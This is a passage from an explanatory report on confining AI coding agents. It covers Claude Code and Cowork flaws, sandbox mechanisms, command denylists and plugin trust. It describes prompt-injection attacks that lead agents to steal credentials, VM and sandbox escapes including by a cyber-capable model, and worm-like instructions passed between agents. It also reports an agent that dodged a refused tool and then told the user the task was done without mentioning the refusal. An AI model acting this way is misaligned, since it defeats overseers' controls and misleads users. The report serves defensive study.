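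Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's consent before it interprets or runs anything from the project's configuration. The company advises other builders to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Asking for consent first is the right order, but the decision still rests with a developer who may never have looked at the settings file.

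### The Armadin dispute

A vendor's reasons for rejecting a vulnerability report show where it thinks the trust boundary lies. On 1 July 2026, the security company Armadin published a way to run commands with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork on Windows, and to remove the machine's network restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin had reported the method to Anthropic on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

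The two companies are concerned with different attackers. Anthropic's virtual machine protects the laptop from the agent. An attacker who already runs code on the laptop is past that boundary and can usually read the user's files without using Cowork. Armadin also wants to protect the virtual machine from other programs on the laptop. Security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so an intruder could hide there with administrator rights and an open network connection. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

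Anthropic's reply is reasonable for the hostile issue. Armadin's attack requires running code on the laptop, which the person who wrote the issue cannot do, so the attack doesn't help an agent confined in the virtual machine. But the reply treats the host as a single trusted zone, while the Cowork service that controls the virtual machine checks that its commands come from Anthropic's software. This suggests that Anthropic meant to keep other local programs out. Anthropic has also moved Cowork's local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host, so a malicious server would start with the access that Armadin's attack requires. The attack might not let the server reach many more files, but it would give it a place to hide.

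The Next Web's later report, *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, describes an attack in the other direction, from Cowork's virtual machine to the Mac hosting it. The attack, which Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July, used a Linux kernel flaw and a writable connection to the host's files to reach login keys and cloud credentials on the host. An attacker who controls only the agent's input might hope to start inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic says the virtual machine enforces the boundary between itself and the host.

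### What official guidance asks for

The many controls in official guidance are so far only recommendations. The main document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

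The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can read a key to the company's cloud account has far more access than this advice allows. They also recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, so that a stolen key would soon be useless.

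Designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A central service should verify authorisation for every request. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval. In Claude Code, the check came too late, after the agent had acted. The agencies also recommend isolating agents where possible and denying them write access to logs.

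However, the guidance does not rank these measures by strength. It lists sandboxes and expiring credentials alongside injection filters and a second agent that reviews tasks. It also recommends that agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are, but prompt injection defeats that judgement. An organisation could adopt many of the recommendations and still have no limit that holds once an attacker has manipulated the model.

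The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how services can identify agents and control what they may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, lists candidate standards, including OAuth, a system for issuing limited access tokens, which MCP already uses. NIST also asks the public for advice, including on how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The proposed project would begin with agents inside organisations and might consider individuals' agents later.

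The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the paper with blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. That month, NIST and the two American agencies behind the May guidance listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary.

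Giving agents separate identities would let a remote service enforce its own limits on them. In the running example, the issue tracker receives the developer's token and cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. If the agent had its own token, with permission to read issues but not comment on them, the tracker's servers would reject any attempt to post the stolen key, regardless of what the model had read. Similarly, Anthropic gives the virtual machine in Claude Cowork a token with reduced rights for a single session, and can revoke that token without cancelling the user's own credentials.

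## How does operating-system isolation confine an agent, and how strong is it?

On the developer's laptop, the kernel opens the cloud key for the agent because the developer's account has permission to read it. Isolation can add rules to the kernel's check, or it can move the agent to an environment where the key does not exist. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) points out that a container and a microVM (a stripped-down virtual machine) have different boundaries and fail in different ways, although people call both kinds of system "isolated". They differ mainly in how much of the host's software a confined program can still send requests to. A flaw in any of that software may let the program out.

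### Process sandboxes

In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, but the kernel checks each system call against the sandbox's rules as well as the account's permissions, and refuses calls that violate either. Any program a sandboxed command starts inherits the rules and cannot remove them.

On macOS, this mechanism is called Seatbelt. The vendor writes a profile of allowed and forbidden operations, and the kernel checks each operation the program attempts against that profile. According to Lisichkin's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (2026), coding agents on macOS almost always apply their profile through the same small command-line tool.

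Linux has several isolation mechanisms that vendors combine. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file tree, the running processes and the network. The program has no path to a file left out of that view. Landlock lets a program give up access to all files outside listed folders and, in newer versions, some network access. Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can't read the file name passed to a call, so it can't protect one particular key, but it can block access to parts of the kernel that the agent's commands never need and that may contain flaws.

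The same settings can have different effects on macOS and Linux. Anthropic publishes a sandbox runtime that puts a whole process, such as Claude Code with all its tools, inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It blocks writes to sensitive files in the project, such as shell start-up files. Anthropic explains that macOS checks these rules at each write, so they also cover files in folders the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected paths once, at launch, and misses anything created later. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review what the agent created during an unattended run.

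Claude Code's built-in shell sandbox uses the same two mechanisms and reduced approval prompts by 84%. By default, it allows reads, limits writes to the project folder and denies network access. If the model follows the hostile issue and runs a shell command to read the cloud key, the kernel opens the file because the account has permission to read it and no sandbox rule forbids it. The key then enters the context, and the harness sends it to the model's provider with the rest of the context, because a sandbox does not change what the model receives.

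The next command tries to connect to the attacker's address. On Linux, the command's private network has no direct route to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks the connection. Traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host, which passes it to approved domains. The attacker's domain isn't approved, so the connection fails and the key stays on the laptop and with the provider.

The default sandbox therefore stops the theft only at the second step. A developer can also block reads of the folder that holds the key, so that a mistake in the network rules alone would not expose it. Both limits apply only to programs inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers run outside it.

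Process sandboxes add little overhead because the operating system starts an ordinary program with some extra rules. Anthropic describes the one in Claude Code as low-latency. That sandbox does not work on native Windows, where developers need Microsoft's Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine instead. The main weakness of process sandboxes is that the sandboxed program still calls the host's kernel directly and can reach any other host service that the rules allow.

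### Default-deny and default-allow

Every sandbox profile needs a default for requests that its other rules don't cover. Under default-deny, the kernel refuses them, so if the author forgets to allow something the agent needs, a build fails and the developer notices. Under default-allow, the kernel lets them through, and nobody may notice a missing restriction until an attacker looks for one.

Google's coding agent Antigravity used a default-allow profile on macOS, which blocks only what it lists. Cohen and colleagues report that the profile left open operating-system features that allowed code to run outside the sandbox. macOS offers programs many services, and a vendor using this kind of profile has to find all the dangerous ones and keep up with each new release. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, calls such a profile "more of a suggestion rather than a restriction",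 which is a little harsh, because Antigravity's profile did block whatever it listed.

Google accepted the report as a valid vulnerability but lowered its severity because it judged the flaw difficult to exploit. An attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an injection. Such attacks may be rare, since Nakibly and Babo found few hidden injections on GitHub. But that is a poor reason to leave the flaw unfixed, because developers routinely open other people's repositories, and a sandbox is meant to protect them when one is hostile.

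Denying everything by default takes more work. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends starting a Seatbelt profile that way, then allowing the few operations that any program needs, and then the specific files and services that this program uses. If a tool has commands that do very different things, such as building a website and serving it, each command gets its own profile. Pillar Security, writing about a list of files that Antigravity's agent may not change, calls a list of permitted files "strictly better" but says it is more painful to maintain and "breaks real work the first week".

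Anthropic's runtime denies network access and most writes by default, and a missing or invalid settings file leaves the agent with too little access rather than too much. If the file is missing, the runtime starts with no network access and only a few writable folders. If the file is invalid, the runtime does not start.

Claude Code's shell sandbox, however, allows reads by default, probably because compilers and package managers read files from all over the system. Developers therefore have to list the secrets it should block, and such lists tend to be incomplete. A developer who lists a cloud key may forget an old backup of it, or the cookies that keep their browser logged in.

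### Containers and gVisor

A container avoids this problem because its files come from a prepared image instead of the laptop. The cloud key is absent unless someone mounts the home directory or copies the key in. A container uses the same kernel features as bubblewrap, usually with a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time. Developers can run all of Claude Code in a container, including its file tools and any local MCP servers. Anthropic's example container adds a default-deny firewall so that the agent can work unattended.

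Containers on a Linux machine share the host's kernel, so a single flaw in the kernel code that handles system calls may be enough for a program to escape its container. Docker on macOS and Windows runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel instead of the laptop's. Brendan Long, a programmer who runs coding agents without permission prompts, names kernel exploits as the biggest worry in *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (2026), because an attacker who reached the desktop account could record keystrokes and steal the password manager's contents.

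gVisor puts another layer between the program and the host's kernel. It is a partial reimplementation of the Linux kernel that runs as an ordinary program, in what engineers call user space. When a confined program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles it itself, using only a small set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would normally need one flaw to take over gVisor and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach. In return, system calls become slower, and programs that depend on kernel features gVisor lacks will not run.

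Anthropic uses gVisor for the temporary containers in which Claude runs code for its web chat, claude.ai. None of that code runs on the user's computer, so gVisor serves to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart. If the developer in the example used claude.ai, Claude could not reach the cloud key, but it could not reach the failing test either, so the developer would have to upload the relevant files and copy the repaired version back.

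### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel. The hypervisor, with help from the processor, gives this guest system its own memory and virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. Programs in the guest send their system calls to the guest's kernel and can reach the host only through the hypervisor, the virtual devices and any folders the host shares. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in one of these or a shared folder that exposes too much.

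Claude Cowork used this design from its first version. The virtual machine had access to the folder the user chose and a settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Anthropic also offers three levels of access to shared folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last prevents a mistaken or malicious command from deleting the user's documents, but not from overwriting them.

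Now suppose the developer runs the coding agent in a virtual machine like this, with only the project folder shared. If the model requests the cloud key, the guest's kernel looks for the file on the guest's own disk and doesn't find it. The developer doesn't have to remember to write a rule that blocks access to the key. But if the project folder contains a copy of the key, the virtual machine shares that with the agent too.

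If the agent had found a key, its connection to the attacker's address would have gone from the guest's kernel to the virtual network card. A filter inside the guest or on the host could block that connection. A program that gains root (full administrator) rights in the guest can switch off the filter inside the guest but not the one on the host. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working after such a takeover. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal, reasoning that the outer layers provide the rest of the protection.

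Virtual machines take longer to start because a whole operating system has to boot, and they add a point of failure. In Cowork's original design, any failure during start-up made the product unusable, which was one reason Anthropic later moved the harness out of the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, if the virtual machine does not start, local sessions can now still use file and web tools and lose only the ability to run shell commands and code.

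MicroVMs such as Firecracker leave out most virtual devices, so they start faster than conventional virtual machines and give an attacker less code to search for flaws. But they need hardware support for virtualisation, which may be missing on a machine that is itself virtual. When Willison asked Claude Code's web version to test a microVM tool, the tool could not run because the environment was already a Firecracker guest. The agent moved the tests to GitHub's automation service, whose machines do support virtualisation.

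| Mechanism | What it shares with the host | What must fail for an escape | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files and services the rules leave open | The kernel, the rules or a reachable host service | Very little delay; strict rules can break developer tools |
| Container | The kernel (on Linux) and mounted folders | The kernel or the container's configuration | A short start-up; someone must prepare an image with the project's tools |
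| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, and mounted folders | Usually gVisor and then the kernel, or the configuration | Slower system calls; some programs do not run |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, virtual devices and shared folders | Any one of these | A full system start-up; memory; host security software cannot see inside |
| MicroVM | The same, with far fewer devices | Any one of these, with less code to attack | A faster start-up; needs hardware support; fewer features |

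Developers can combine these mechanisms. Long's agents run in a virtual machine with 20 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory, more memory than most laptops could spare. They use Podman, an alternative to Docker, to run containers without administrator rights. Machine-learning jobs run in a separate gVisor sandbox on the host. That sandbox can use the same graphics card as Long's desktop. This arrangement protects the host better than it protects the agents' keys. The agents need many of those keys to work, so the keys stay inside the virtual machine, and Long relies on narrow permissions and spending limits to reduce the damage from a leak.

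### SharedRoot

A virtual machine protects the key only if the key is out of reach. SharedRoot, Accomplish AI's July 2026 attack on local Cowork sessions, showed that the key was within reach on a Mac. The attack started from an ordinary session with one connected folder and a single short message. The agent then read and wrote files across the host without a permission prompt from Cowork.

Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's whole file system and relied on the guest's kernel to block every user except root. A flaw in that kernel, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, let an ordinary guest user become root. The agent could then reach anything that the logged-in Mac user could. In the running example, the agent could have used this flaw to reach the cloud key, even though an ordinary search of the virtual machine's disk would not have found it.

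Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users were exposed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default. Users who stayed with local sessions remained exposed unless they hardened the set-up themselves. Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. But updating the guest's kernel closes only that route to root, and another such flaw would expose the same files. Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the share read-only. Limiting the share to those folders is the better remedy, because a read-only share would still let the agent read the key.

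Running sessions in the cloud deals with the problem for most users, because the agent's code no longer runs next to their files. Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox that cannot reach private network addresses and holds only credentials that expire within hours. If the agent needs a local file, it must request it through the Claude desktop app, which provides access only to connected folders. Users give up some privacy, since Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens. Local sessions remain for existing desktop deployments. On the Pro and Max plans, local sessions are limited to tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026.

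### What the host's security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and connections for signs of an intrusion. A process sandbox hardly affects EDR, because the agent's commands still run as ordinary processes on the host. But EDR cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine, as the Armadin dispute showed, or in cloud sessions, which run on other computers.

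A sandbox can let its owner see what happens inside it. Security researchers use sandboxes to observe how suspicious software behaves (Krzyzanowski, 2020, *Application Sandboxing*). But they control the monitoring, while a company that uses Cowork depends on the records Anthropic provides. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, complained that Anthropic's audit logs, compliance interface and data exports all left out Cowork activity. The one remaining channel omitted prompts and tool names by default. Anthropic has since added Cowork to the compliance interface, but the interface does not provide live monitoring.

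The risk from this blind spot depends on what the virtual machine contains and can reach. A company may reasonably accept it if the machine holds one project folder and no keys, since an intruder would have less to take. It would be harder to justify if the machine had production credentials and open network access, because the company would be unable to monitor the place where it most needs to detect an attack.

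### Did the standard components hold?

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had been "dependable" across its three products, and that the component that failed was a network proxy it had written itself. Well-resourced attackers had tested the standard components for years before AI agents existed, while nobody outside the company had tested the proxy.

Flaws published in the following months mostly fit this pattern. In Armadin's attack on Cowork for Windows, the fault lay in Anthropic's own service for controlling the virtual machine, not in Microsoft's hypervisor. SiliconANGLE reports that the service passed on parts of a request without inspecting them and relied on the requesting program to stay within its own session. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Cowork for Mac that also came from Anthropic's code. The app did not verify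 the contents of the virtual machine's disk image before starting the machine, so a program already running on the Mac could alter the image, and the changes would take effect at every later start. A later version fixes this.

SharedRoot fits this pattern less neatly. Apple's hypervisor was not breached, and Anthropic chose to share the whole file system. But the attack also needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is a standard component too. The kernel was not on Anthropic's list of dependable parts, yet Cowork relied on it to keep the agent away from the user's files. Standard components can therefore fail too, but careful design limits the damage. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, the same kernel flaw would have given the agent very little extra access to the host.

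Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped an ordinary virtual machine built from standard parts, but did not escape Firecracker. The test covered one computer, and the model was explicitly told to break out and could study the host from outside, so an agent that merely reads a hostile issue would have a harder task. Even so, a virtual machine's record of resisting human attackers is weaker evidence that it will contain a model that can search for flaws for hours without tiring. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduces the result with "It won't work". This is too sweeping, since the model did not escape Firecracker, although Trail of Bits acknowledges that it might have done so with more time.

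Trail of Bits recommends minimal virtual machines, fast security updates, live monitoring and a fresh environment for each task. Fast updates may be the hardest to accept, because many administrators prefer older, stable systems that receive fixes late. For the developer in the example, the choice of model also matters, because a process sandbox that would easily contain a small model may not contain one with expert security skills if an attacker can get it to attempt an escape.

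Anthropic's lesson is still good advice for companies that build agents. They should review their own proxies, services and shared folders first, because outsiders have examined these least. The lesson is weaker as evidence about hypervisors and kernels, because it rests on one company's experience with three products.

### Is a sandbox enough?

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that its models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green (2026) responded with *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, an attempt to judge the debate about containment. One of his main concerns would remain even if every sandbox worked.

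In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, which changed the behavior of the agents that read them. Green argues that email, workplace chat or shared documents could also carry instructions between personal agents that different people run. Injected text that makes each agent pass it on would then spread like a computer worm, without any agent leaving its sandbox.

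The remote issue tracker in the running example is a shared store of this kind. Even if the developer ran the agent in a microVM with no keys and a strict network filter, the agent might still copy the hostile instruction into a comment, because the tracker connection is meant to let it write comments. Another developer's agent could later read that comment, perhaps on a laptop with no sandbox.

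## Why is it not enough to restrict a single tool?

A limit protects a resource only if it covers every route the agent can take to it. The developer in the running example could put the agent's shell in a strict sandbox and still expose the cloud key, because the file tools run outside the sandbox and can read the file that contains it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general principle of complete mediation in 1975, which requires every access to a protected object to pass a check. This is hard to achieve in coding agents because their tools overlap. As *Metis* (2026) notes, tools with the same effect may pass through different checks, so a permission gate needs to come with a statement of which routes it covers.

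### Five routes to three resources

The table below compares two partial measures on the developer's laptop, where everything runs under the developer's account. The first is a sandbox around the shell alone, which allows work in the project folder but blocks access to the key and the network. The second is a rule that keeps the file tools inside the project folder. "Open" means that neither measure closes the route. If one measure closes a route, the other leaves it open.

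| Route | Project files | Cloud key | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Open | Closed by the shell sandbox | Closed by the shell sandbox |
| File tools | Open | Closed by the file-tool rule | No route |
| Code runner | Open | Open | Open |
| Plugin | Open | Open | Open |
| Local MCP server | Open | Open | Open |

Access to the project, shown in the first column, has to stay open because the agent cannot fix a test without editing the project. The shell sandbox and the file-tool rule each close one of the five routes to the key, so a developer who applies both still leaves three open. The sandbox also closes one of the four routes to the network, but the file-tool rule closes none. The harness also has its own connection to the remote issue tracker, which neither measure affects.

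The table shows what the operating system would permit, but an attacker who controls only the text of an issue can't use all of that access equally well. The code runner executes whatever program the model writes, so it is as useful to an attacker as the shell. The plugin and the database server run fixed code, and the model can only request what that code offers. A server that only answers database queries will not normally return a file from the home directory, but its process can read that file, so a flaw in the server or a malicious server author could expose it.

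If the harness runs the model's scripts through the shell tool, the shell sandbox also covers the code runner, so it closes the path in the third row as well as the one in the first.

### A rule that covered one tool

In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a rule covers only one of several tools. They connected three small OpenAI models to a real file server with separate tools for moving, copying and writing files. A user asked the agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. Company policy forbade this, but the rule enforcing it blocked only the tool for moving files.

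The list reached the vendor's folder in 30 of 60 runs. In 21 of these, the agent copied the file and never tried the blocked tool, so the rule had no effect. In the other nine, one model tried to move the file, received the refusal and then copied it. It did this only when the refusal ended with an ordinary troubleshooting tip that suggested a different tool. Without the tip, it gave up in all ten runs. The model chose the copy tool by itself instead of using the one suggested, then told the user that the job was done and did not mention the refusal.

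Nobody was attacking the agent in this experiment, but an attacker could deliberately write an issue that gives the model the same encouragement. The attacker would not need to know which tools the developer had restricted, because the model can look for an open route itself. The rates are rough, since the experiment had only ten runs per condition and no large models, but any model could have used the gap in the rule.

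Lian and colleagues also tried having the harness record each refusal and block any later call with the same effect. This eliminated the detours in simulated tasks with four models, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers had defined in advance which calls produced the forbidden effect. To apply the same method to shell commands, a harness would first have to determine the effect of an arbitrary command.

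### Lists of forbidden commands

Many developers restrict the shell with a denylist, a list of commands that the harness refuses to run. In public policy files for Google's Gemini CLI, Lian and colleagues found 468 such rules for the shell, 437 of which matched the start of a command or another pattern in its text. One policy author reported writing 145 bypasses to test an earlier list, which let 94 of them through.

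These rules apply to the text of a command, while the developer cares about its effect. Chen and Lin (2026) formalize this difference in *One Goal, Many Commands*. A rule is a function *r*(*c*, **a**) that takes a command *c* and its arguments **a** and returns "blocked" or "not blocked". An operation, such as reading a file, is a function *o* that maps the machine's state before the command to its state afterwards. A denylist fully blocks *o* only if, for every pair (*c*, **a**) that produces *o*, at least one rule returns "blocked".

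No list of command names can both guarantee that the agent won't read a particular file and leave the shell useful. The shell is a programming language, so it can build commands out of stored text and start interpreters for other languages, each with its own ways to read a file. The agent can also write and run a new program, which won't be on any list drawn up beforehand. Better analysis of the text helps only up to a point, because no general method can decide from a program's text whether it will ever open a particular file, for the same reason that none can decide whether a program will ever finish. A filter can require approval for commands it can't fully parse, as Claude Code does, but one that refused every program whose behaviour it couldn't predict would block much of a developer's ordinary work.

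Chen and Lin collected 1,709 lists of blocked commands from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode to see how incomplete such lists are. They looked at seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting. A language model proposed which of these operations each command on a standard Linux system could perform, and the researchers tested its proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked at least one way of performing it missed another. Blocking file reading completely would require adding an average of 217 commands to a list.

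The study infers what each list was meant to block from what the blocked commands can do, so it may fault some lists for missing things they were never meant to stop. But it understates the problem in other ways, because the language model found only some of the alternatives and the researchers did not count combinations of commands. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford a similar search.

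Chen and Lin found evidence for two causes of these gaps. Developers tend to miss commands that few people use, and they leave multi-purpose commands off the list, probably because the agent needs them for legitimate work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Writing a longer list is tedious but would fix the first problem. The second has no such remedy, because blocking every multi-purpose command would also block much of the agent's legitimate work. Vendors' own lists have gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that always need review because they can run arbitrary code, and Chen and Lin found an omission in it.

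Denylists are still useful against mistakes. An agent about to delete the wrong folder will usually write the deletion command in its standard form, and a rule will catch it. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes the deny rules in Hermes Agent as a guardrail against "an honest-but-wrong agent", not a sandbox against a deliberately hostile process. Anthropic similarly explains that a rule about shell commands in Claude Code covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

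### Lists of permitted commands

An allowlist specifies the commands that may run without approval. As with a default-deny sandbox profile, anything the author overlooked stays restricted. But the author has to judge that every listed command is harmless, which is rarely clear from the command's name alone.

OpenAI's Codex CLI shipped with a list of commands it treated as safe, which ran outside the sandbox and without the user's approval. One was a Git command that normally just displays an earlier change to the code. With certain options it can also write to a file, but Codex checked only the command's name. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that hostile text in documentation could therefore lead the agent to write content chosen by the attacker to a file on the host, and that this could result in the attacker's code running under the developer's account.

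Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. OpenAI rated it 8.6 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February, and Fogel published the details in July. The staff who first handled the report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel had to explain that the model might follow it another time, and that nothing else would stop the command if it did.

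According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and asks for approval unless the command is read-only. This is the right correction, and Cohen and colleagues recommend going further by judging each command together with its arguments, working directory, configuration and possible side effects. But a checker that inspects arguments has to interpret them exactly as the shell will. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), a record that OpenAI filed in September, describes a later flaw in which Codex classified certain PowerShell commands as safe because its parser interpreted them differently from PowerShell.

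Even a perfect reading of a command's text can't always show what the command will do. The developer in the example would sensibly let the agent run the project's tests without asking. That command looks the same every time, but it runs whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited them. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out that an agent with permission to run code it has written can get around every other rule that the harness checks before a command starts. A limit on such a program has to apply while the program runs. In trials described in *AuthorityLens* (2026), an agent evaded the check on deletion commands and could then delete files inside its workspace, but the sandbox still protected files outside it.

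### What the vendors' controls cover

Zed's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, distinguishes tool permissions from sandboxes. Permissions determine whether an action may start, and a sandbox limits what the action can do while running. Both leave gaps when they cover only some tools, and vendors document many of these gaps themselves.

| Product and control | What it covers | What it leaves open |
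|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandboxed shell tool | Shell commands and the programs they start | Built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks |
| Claude Code, rules for the web-fetch tool | Pages fetched with that tool | Network access from the shell |
| Hermes Agent, command rules | Commands in the terminal tool | Direct system calls by scripts in the code runner |
| Hermes Agent, file-write guards | Two file-editing tools | The terminal |
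| Zed, sandbox | The terminal and fetch tools | Language servers, extensions, external agents and the built-in Git client |

Anthropic says the sandboxed shell tool on its own is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs", even when a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's other isolation options all enclose the whole Claude Code process.

A developer who keeps to the shell sandbox has to block the key twice to hide it from both shell commands and the built-in file tools. According to a University of Vermont support page updated in August 2026, permission rules govern the file tools, and the sandbox's read rules govern shell commands and their child processes. Even with both blocks in place, the plugin's hooks and the database server can read the key without Claude Code's approval.

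In Hermes Agent, the file tools can't overwrite stored cloud credentials, but the terminal runs under the same account and can both read and overwrite them. Nous Research also warns that a script in the code runner can call the operating system directly, without being checked against the list of dangerous command patterns. When a user types a request in an ordinary local session, such a script can read and change files without an approval prompt. Similarly, the page-reading tool refuses addresses on the private network, but the terminal has no such check.

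For users who need containment, Nous Research's guide for personal machines recommends running the terminal in a container or on another computer. This stops the terminal from reaching the key, but plugins still can. The company's security policy calls for isolating the whole process, not just the terminal, when an agent reads outside content. A developer who read only the guide could reasonably think that moving the terminal was enough.

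Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, Zed's also limits which sites the agent's fetch tool may contact. But by default, its terminal commands can read most of the disk, including the cloud key. If the sandbox fails to start on Linux, Zed may also run a command without it, with a warning in the tool's output. The shell would then regain the access listed in its row of the matrix above, in the middle of a session.

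### The same flaws in many products

These gaps recur across the industry. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks summarised the flaws they had reported to makers of coding agents. Command injection, in which an unapproved command gets past the harness's check, accounted for 26 reports across 16 products. Another 43 reports across 15 products concerned file access, and 13 across five products concerned sandbox escapes. The researchers had made at least 81 reports when they stopped counting.

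Ashkenazi and Tsukerman observe that the sandboxes cover only the tool that runs commands, and that commands on an allowlist usually run outside them. Most of the command and file flaws therefore also let an agent bypass a sandbox, so the figure of 13 understates how often an agent could escape. They advise users to run the agent in a container or virtual machine.

The counts are weak evidence about which product is safest, because they depend on how much time the researchers spent on each one. Public vulnerability records are no better guide, because the reports had led to only 18 entries in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, including some reserved but not yet public, while vendors fixed or acknowledged many more flaws. Some vendors did not agree that running an attacker's program after a prompt injection was a severe problem. The researchers conclude in their talk's abstract,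 reproduced in Thinkst's *Bad Vibes* (2026), that vendors are making similar, fundamental mistakes. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that each class of flaw appeared in so many products.

### When a narrow limit works

Narrow tools and read-only permissions do limit the damage an agent can cause when no general-purpose tool reaches the same resource. In a second version of their customer-list experiment, for example, Lian and colleagues replaced the rule about moving files with one that covered every tool able to write to the vendor's folder. The agents still looked for a way around it, and one model tried to copy the file in all ten runs in which the refusal included the troubleshooting tip. But the list did not reach the folder in any of 60 runs. The agents could still do legitimate work. When no policy applied and the move tool broke down, each model finished the task in at least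 seven of ten runs.

The rule could cover every route because the agent had no shell or code runner, and the file server offered a fixed set of tools that the researchers could check one by one. A single general-purpose tool with access to the folder would have made the rule ineffective.

An agent that only sorts incoming issues could work under similar limits, because it only needs to read issues and attach labels. If it has no other tools, an attacker who takes control of it can mislabel issues but has no tool that reads the cloud key or runs a program. Claude Code lets a developer deny a whole tool, which removes it from the model's context. This is a much stronger restriction than denying some of the tool's uses.

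For this to work, each tool has to be narrow in what it can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) warns that one permission may cover both listing files and deleting them, and that an agent can combine separately approved tools to read private data and send it out. Someone also has to keep the list of routes up to date, which is difficult even for specialists. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents a design that checks agents' tool calls in the operating system's kernel. The paper first claimed that all 123 paths through the system included a check, but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six system calls with no check. On the developer's laptop, every new plugin or server adds a row to the matrix.

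The coding agent in the running example must be able to run programs because it has to run the failing test. Narrow limits can still protect some of what it uses. If the local database server logs in with a read-only account, the database will reject any change the agent requests through that server. This works only if the agent has no other way to access the database. If the project's settings file contains an administrator's password for the same database, the agent can read the password and log in from the shell.

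## What is being trusted when an agent loads plugins and external tool servers?

A developer who adds a plugin or an MCP server to an agent takes on two risks. The code may be malicious or have a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Even if the code is sound, the text it passes to the model may contain injected instructions. How much damage the code can do depends mostly on where it runs.

### Where the added code runs

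On a laptop with no sandbox, the four common kinds of addition have the following access.

| Addition | Where its code runs | What that code can read | How it can change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin inside the harness | In the harness's own process | The harness's memory, including the conversation and credentials, and every file the account can open | Through an update |
| Local MCP server | In a separate process on the laptop | The requests it receives, the credentials in its settings, and every file the account can open | Through an update |
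| Remote MCP server | On its operator's machines | The requests it receives, and whatever the developer's token allows on the service | At any time |
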